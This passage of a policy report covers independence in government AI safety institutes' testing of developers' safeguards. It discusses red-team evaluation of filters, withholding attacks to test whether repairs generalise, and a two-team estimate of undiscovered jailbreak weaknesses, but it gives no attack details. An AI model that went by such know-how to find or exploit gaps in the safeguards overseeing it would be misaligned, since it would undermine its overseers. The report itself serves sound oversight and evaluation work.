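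The article covers only notified bodies, so it does not govern AISI or the US institute. Companies can assess most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act themselves, without a notified body. The main exceptions are some biometric systems and AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices.

The rules on notified bodies began to apply in August 2025, but the requirements for high-risk systems that these bodies are meant to check do not yet apply. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed those requirements to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). It will probably be years before anyone can tell whether the consultancy ban makes these assessments more reliable.

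### Who is separated, and what they may tell each other

| Rule | Who must stay apart | What information may cross |
|---|---|---|
| Government Auditing Standards | Auditors from management's decisions, and sometimes helpers from the audit team | The independence rules set no general limit, but auditors must document the help |
| Workplace consultation | Consultants and their managers from inspectors | Employers' names and files reach inspectors only in limited cases, chiefly when a serious hazard goes uncorrected |
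| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Certifiers from all management system consultancy | Certifiers may give companies findings and general information, but no specific solutions |
| ISO/IEC 17020, Type C | The person who designs an item from the person who inspects it | The body must divide responsibilities, but the two people may share what they know |
| EU AI Act, Article 31 | Notified bodies from development and consultancy | Findings go to the company and the authorities but stay confidential otherwise |

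Only the workplace programme restricts what advisers may tell assessors. The restriction encourages employers to be open with consultants and stops the consultant's opinion from influencing the inspector. But an inspector can see an unguarded saw without reading a file, whereas a red team that knew nothing of a safeguard's design or past failures would probably test it less well.

### The FDA and aducanumab

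The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell a drug, and it also advises them on how to test it. In March 2019, Biogen stopped two large trials of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, because an early analysis predicted they would fail. When more data came in, one trial appeared to show that a high dose slowed patients' decline, while the other still showed no benefit. FDA staff then worked closely with Biogen on how to interpret the results.

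FDA and Biogen also wrote a joint briefing document for the agency's outside advisers, who normally receive a separate document from each. FDA's own statistical reviewer disagreed with the favourable interpretation. In November 2020 the advisers considered whether the successful trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten voted no and one was uncertain. FDA still approved the drug in June 2021, under a faster procedure called accelerated approval. The agency treated the drug's removal of amyloid plaques, which are protein deposits in the brain, as a sign that patients were reasonably likely to benefit.

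After investigating FDA's approval of the drug Aduhelm, the staff of two House committees called the process "rife with irregularities" in *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022). They counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantial e-mail exchanges between FDA and Biogen in the year from July 2019, and found that FDA had not followed its own rules for documenting them. FDA replied that it had based its decision on a scientific evaluation of the data, and that frequent contact with companies was part of its job. It said an internal review had found the contacts appropriate, but that it had started making changes in line with the committees' recommendations.

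FDA's acting head asked for an independent investigation in 2021. The health department's inspector general then reviewed 24 drugs that had received accelerated approval, and in January 2025 reported concerns about three of them, including aducanumab. The inspector general recommended that FDA keep proper minutes of its meetings with companies.

This doesn't prove that working with Biogen caused the approval. FDA officials may have been persuaded by the argument about plaques, or by the lack of other treatments. The plaque argument later gained some support when lecanemab, another drug that removes plaques, modestly slowed patients' decline in a large trial. But officials who had spent months helping to interpret the data were badly placed to judge that interpretation. The incomplete records also made it hard for others to tell how much those officials had influenced it.

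The outside advisers had taken no part in the joint work, and they rejected its main conclusion even after reading a briefing document that Biogen had helped write. Their vote was advisory, so FDA could still approve the drug.

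## Choosing measures to keep help and assessment apart

An institute that keeps helping developers can protect its assessments in several ways, but none of them addresses every source of bias. The table starts with the measure that restricts the institute most and ends with a legal right of access, because that restricts developers instead.

| Measure | Bias it treats | Main cost | How failure would show |
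|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on advisory work | Self-review and much of familiarity | Developers lose expert help, so repairs take longer | Reports of weaknesses contain detailed designs for repairs |
| Separate bodies | Self-review and familiarity | Two staffs from a small pool of experts, and an assessor who starts with less knowledge | The two bodies share staff or take informal orders from the same office |
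| Separate teams | Self-review and familiarity in individual testers | More testers for each safeguard | A shared manager softens the assessors' drafts |
| Second assessor | Self-review, and self-interest if the developer did not choose it | Time, money and more people holding sensitive information | It repeats the institute's tests instead of designing its own |
| Withheld attacks | Scores inflated by repairs that fit only the reported attacks | Known weaknesses stay open longer | The safeguard blocks the withheld attacks but not close variants, which suggests a leak |
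| Rotation and cooling-off | Familiarity and the hope of a job | Loss of testers who know the safeguard | Testers' last reports before joining a developer are unusually mild |
| Published terms | A developer's control over what the institute reports | Harder negotiations over access | Reports come out late or with gaps that the terms do not explain |
| Disclosure of earlier help | None directly, but readers can allow for self-review | Record-keeping | A developer mentions help that the assessment left out |
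| Legal right of access | Self-interest that comes from needing access | Legislation, and perhaps less voluntary openness | Access arrives late or shrinks after critical reports |

### Bans, separate bodies and separate teams

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the AI proposal closest to the American audit rule. It calls for restrictions on non-audit services and "strict boundaries" between audits and work such as consulting. It is mainly about private auditors, but it lists government entities as possible auditors.

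A total ban on advice would stop an institute from telling a developer that its filter needs to read the whole conversation. A narrower ban on choosing or designing repairs would remove the worst self-review and still let testers report what they find, but it would slow some repairs. A developer's engineers might need three weeks to work out a repair that an institute's tester could have designed in two days. If the model is already public, attackers would have that extra time to exploit the flaw. The ban could therefore allow an institute to design an urgent repair, provided it doesn't assess that safeguard while the design is in use.

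Creating separate bodies for advice and assessment would take more people than the institutes have. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) estimates very roughly that auditing advanced AI could require hundreds of public employees in a jurisdiction the size of the US or the EU. Splitting an institute as small as CAISI would probably leave both bodies too weak to do their jobs. Formal separation may also provide little independence in practice. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) describes CAISI as an independent division of the Commerce Department, yet a White House office had CAISI officials report to it informally.

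A cheaper measure is to use separate teams within the institute for help and assessment. Brundage and colleagues point to the "clean teams" that companies use in mergers, whose members see confidential information but stay out of decisions that it could bias. An institute could similarly let its advisers give the assessors the safeguard's design and the developer's policies, but not the advisers' opinion of the repairs. Both teams would still answer to a director who wants the institute's help to look successful. The institute could keep the assessors' first draft so that a later reviewer can see what changed before publication.

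### A second assessor

A second assessor can find problems that the first never looked for, even if the first doesn't favour the developer. Raji and colleagues describe how NIST, the US institute's parent agency, regularly tested facial recognition systems for years without measuring how error rates differed between demographic groups. It began measuring those differences only after outside researchers published the Gender Shades audit. NIST then found that some groups were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified.

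Stein and colleagues suggest that public bodies should run the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings. Private firms under public oversight could test models from the outside and audit developers' security and management. They based this on nine American auditing regimes, including those for aviation and medical software, and looked at who did the auditing rather than how well it worked.

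Under this division, a private firm could retest a hacking safeguard, but a filter against biological weapons would probably need a second government team. The British and American institutes could retest safeguards for each other if they agreed beforehand that only one would advise on any given safeguard. Because the American institute has stopped publishing its results, it would also have to share them with at least the British institute.

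Developers have begun to invite several evaluators. Anthropic works with the nonprofit METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Invited evaluators can disagree with the developer. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Still, Anthropic chose all three evaluators. A ministry that wants a second opinion on an institute's work should itself choose the assessor.

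### Estimating what both teams missed

Two teams that test the same safeguard separately can also estimate how many weaknesses neither has found. Suppose team A finds 12 weaknesses and team B finds 10, and 8 appear on both lists. Team B found 8 of team A's 12, or two thirds. If it also found two thirds of all the weaknesses, then its 10 are two thirds of the total, which must be 15:

12 × 10 / 8 = 15

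One team found 12 weaknesses and the other found 10, with 8 in common, so together they know of 14. The overlap suggests a total of about 15 (12 × 10 ÷ 8), which leaves about one still to be found. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

Now suppose that only 4 weaknesses appear on both lists. Team B found only a third of the 12 weaknesses that team A found, so the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 4 = 30. The teams have found 18 between them, which leaves about 12 undiscovered. Each team has found as many weaknesses as before, so someone who read only one team's report could not tell the two cases apart.

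The formula assumes that team B is as likely to find the weaknesses team A missed as the ones A found. If the teams think alike, B is more likely to find the ones A found, and the estimate comes out too low. For example, a filter might have 40 weaknesses, of which 16 are open to familiar kinds of attack and 24 need a method that neither team knows. If each team finds 12 of the 16 and they share 9, the estimate is 12 × 12 / 9 = 16. The teams have found 15 between them, so they would report that about one remained, when 25 did. The second team should therefore have different training and tools, and preferably a different employer. If the teams divide the search between them, they overlap less and the estimate comes out too high.

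Team B should finish its own search before reading team A's reports, or it will find the same weaknesses because it read about them. After that, it can read the reports and continue testing, so the institute loses only some time and keeps what team A learned. Both teams must also test the same version of the safeguard.

Whoever decides whether two attacks exploit the same weakness should belong to neither team. If team A has advised the developer, it has a motive to call team B's discoveries variants of its own, which would increase the overlap and lower the estimate. The estimate is also rough when the numbers are small. If the teams in the first example had shared 6 weaknesses instead of 8, the estimate would have been 20. The formula also counts a trivial gap and a universal jailbreak as one weakness each, so a decision-maker needs the list of weaknesses as well as the total.

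### Attacks the developer has not seen

An institute can withhold some of the attacks it finds from the developer to check whether a repair works more generally. Suppose it finds 12 attacks and reports 8. If the repaired filter blocks all 8 but only one of the other 4, the engineers have mostly fixed the attacks they were shown.

NIST already runs a programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. Brundage and colleagues want secure testing environments where developers can neither watch nor influence the tests. AISI and Anthropic have tried software for this, but only on small systems not in public use.

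Withholding attacks doesn't correct for the testers' blind spots, because the same people found all 12. It also leaves known weaknesses unfixed. An institute should therefore withhold attacks before the model is released, and share them early enough for the developer to fix the weaknesses. If the model is already public and an attack could help someone make a weapon, the institute should report it at once and accept a less informative retest.

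### Staff moves and the AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has written AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations of AI systems. Under it, a developer may not control its evaluator or make payment depend on the results, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest. The forum says early adopters include METR, SecureBio and the research nonprofit Transluce.

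In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the standard is full of loopholes. Its employment question covers only whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work" for the developer or a direct competitor. Someone who left the developer last month, has just finished consulting for it or is waiting for a job offer from it could truthfully answer no. Scientific journals' questions usually cover a longer period, which is the previous 48 months at one journal that Bak-Coleman cites.

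One of METR's evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic while METR assessed the company, and METR still answered "No" to its checklist question about simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures page for the job talks, so METR seems to have told readers more than the question required.

The gap on past consulting matters most for institutes because it can leave self-review undisclosed. In one of Bak-Coleman's examples, a researcher consulted for OpenAI on the risk that AI could manipulate people's opinions, and OpenAI credited the researcher in its report on GPT-4o. The researcher later co-wrote a Transluce evaluation that covered the same model. An institute could likewise answer no to the employment question even if its staff were assessing a filter they had helped design. The general duty to disclose conflicts arguably covers both cases, but a tester can overlook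 a general duty more easily than a direct question.

Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 cannot deal with a developer's power to withhold future access. Tighter wording would not solve this, since no disclosure form can reduce an evaluator's dependence on the developer for that access.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), Bak-Coleman objects more broadly that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that support many private evaluators, and that staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks whether the public would trust a group with similar ties to check oil or tobacco companies. Government institutes avoid most of the funding problem because they receive public money, but they hire from the same small pool of experts.

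Long cooling-off periods would worsen that shortage. Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees of a developer could do a narrow technical job on an audit but not lead it. An institute could treat its own advisers the same way, letting them answer factual questions about a safeguard while others test it and write the conclusions.

A fixed waiting period works better for people who change jobs than for preventing self-review. GAO's warning about systems that stay in use applies here too, so former advisers should wait until their design is out of use, however long that takes.

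### Published terms and disclosure of earlier help

Two METR documents show what readers can learn from the published terms of a review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it, but that it had redacted nothing and its comments had led only to minor changes. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which of them depended on the missing evidence. Readers can tell from these disclosures that they have to take more of the November assessment on trust.

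The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 people, would allow redactions only temporarily and only to protect interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property. It also calls for evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. That condition would do little to constrain a government institute, which can spend months working on a developer's safeguards without doing any commercial business.

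An institute's terms should state who picks the model version and the forbidden requests for each test, and whether the developer can delay, redact or veto the report. They should also state what the developer may say about the institute's opinion. Such a term would have made it clear whether AISI approved OpenAI's wording in 2025.

*Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a checklist for reporting the circumstances of an AI evaluation, drawn from a survey of 28 earlier works. An institute could add a short statement of its earlier help to the developer. It might read, "From March to June, six of our staff reported 12 weaknesses in this filter to the developer. We suggested three repairs and designed none. Two of the six also worked on this assessment." A hospital could learn most of what it needs to know about self-review from those three sentences. The statement would not make the two testers more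 impartial, and it would be no use at an institute that publishes nothing.

### A legal right of access

Raji and colleagues found that every audit system they surveyed gave auditors some way to obtain confidential information, while outside assessors of AI struggled to get it. Stein and colleagues want regulators to guarantee that access.

The EU has gone further than Britain or the US. Its AI Act lets the European Commission examine general-purpose models. Under draft rules from 2026, the Commission could inspect a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and get any level of access that the developer's own employees have, according to a comment on the draft by the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risks. AISI would need a British law to get similar powers.

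A legal right of access would make it safer for an institute to criticise a developer, but it might also end some voluntary cooperation. In 2025, for example, Anthropic gave testers a record of its known vulnerabilities, whereas a developer acting under compulsion might hand over only what the law listed. Even a law granting broad access would not prevent self-review, because an institute could still be assessing its own design.

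Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors count it against a company if it refuses access without a good reason (an "adverse inference"). An institute could do something similar without new powers by publishing a list of the models it asked to test and did not receive. It would have to include the reasons, since it would have been unfair, for example, to blame OpenAI in September 2026 for a delay that the White House had requested.

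### Which proposals cover government institutes

Stein and colleagues, who write specifically about AI safety institutes, suggest paying for them partly with fees from industry. This would weaken the institutes' main advantage over auditors. A levy on all developers would give each one much less influence than a payment for a particular test, but funding assessments from taxes would still be safer.

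Brundage and colleagues' proposal would cover an institute that acted as an auditor, and any institute could adopt AEF-1 voluntarily, but neither has legal force. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a plan to score the outside evaluators that developers use to meet their duties under the AI Act. The scores would cover expertise and independence, including freedom from a developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. An institute that took no money could score well on these criteria even if it had designed the safeguard it was testing.

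The main American bills cover only private verifiers. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed private organisations to audit their risk management, according to the Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. Connecticut has enacted a pilot scheme that can approve up to five such organisations. The essay objects that developers would usually choose and pay their own verifiers, and proposes compulsory liability insurance so that insurers would lose money if they misjudged a risk.

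Other proposals keep private evaluators but change who funds them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that an independent body accredit and fund evaluators. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* would have the leading developers pay into a common fund. Both resemble the central fund in the Gujarat trial. They address evaluators' financial dependence on the developers they assess, a problem that government institutes mostly do not have, but they could help create the second assessors that institutes need.

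### Choosing measures for three cases

An institute that gives only private feedback can help as much as it likes, even by designing repairs. It should record every suggestion and who made it, because someone may later ask it for an assessment. It should also get the developer to agree not to quote the institute's opinion of the safeguards in public, because a single blog post could turn private feedback into a public assessment.

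Before publishing an assessment of a safeguard, the institute should use that record to classify its earlier work as reporting, recommending or designing, and then take these steps:

1. If its staff chose or designed a repair that is still in use, give the assessment to people who took no part, and have an outside assessor check any favourable conclusion.
2. If its staff only reported weaknesses or made suggestions that the developer was free to refuse, let them take part, but have at least one new tester search first without reading their reports.
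3. Include attacks that the developer has not seen.
4. Publish the terms and the earlier help with the results.
5. If no suitable new testers or outside assessor are available, publish the weaknesses and give no opinion on how strong the safeguard is.

The last step still allows the institute to publish weaknesses because others can check them by rerunning the attacks.

When a release decision depends on the assessment, the institute should agree in advance not to design any part of the safeguard. Whoever relies on the result, such as a regulator or a ministry buying the model, should choose a second team from outside the institute. Both teams should test the exact version the developer plans to release. If the developer supplies the wrong version, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5, or allows too little time, the decision-maker should treat the safeguard as unverified. Brundage and colleagues recommend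 that an audit's conclusions lapse when the system changes materially, so a major change to the safeguard should trigger a new test.

The decision-maker can then use the two-team estimate, but should give a high estimate more weight than a low one. If the teams searched separately and found only 18 of an estimated 30 weaknesses, that is a good reason to delay the release and keep testing. If they found 14 of an estimated 15, the safeguard may be nearly sound, or the teams may have missed the same weaknesses.
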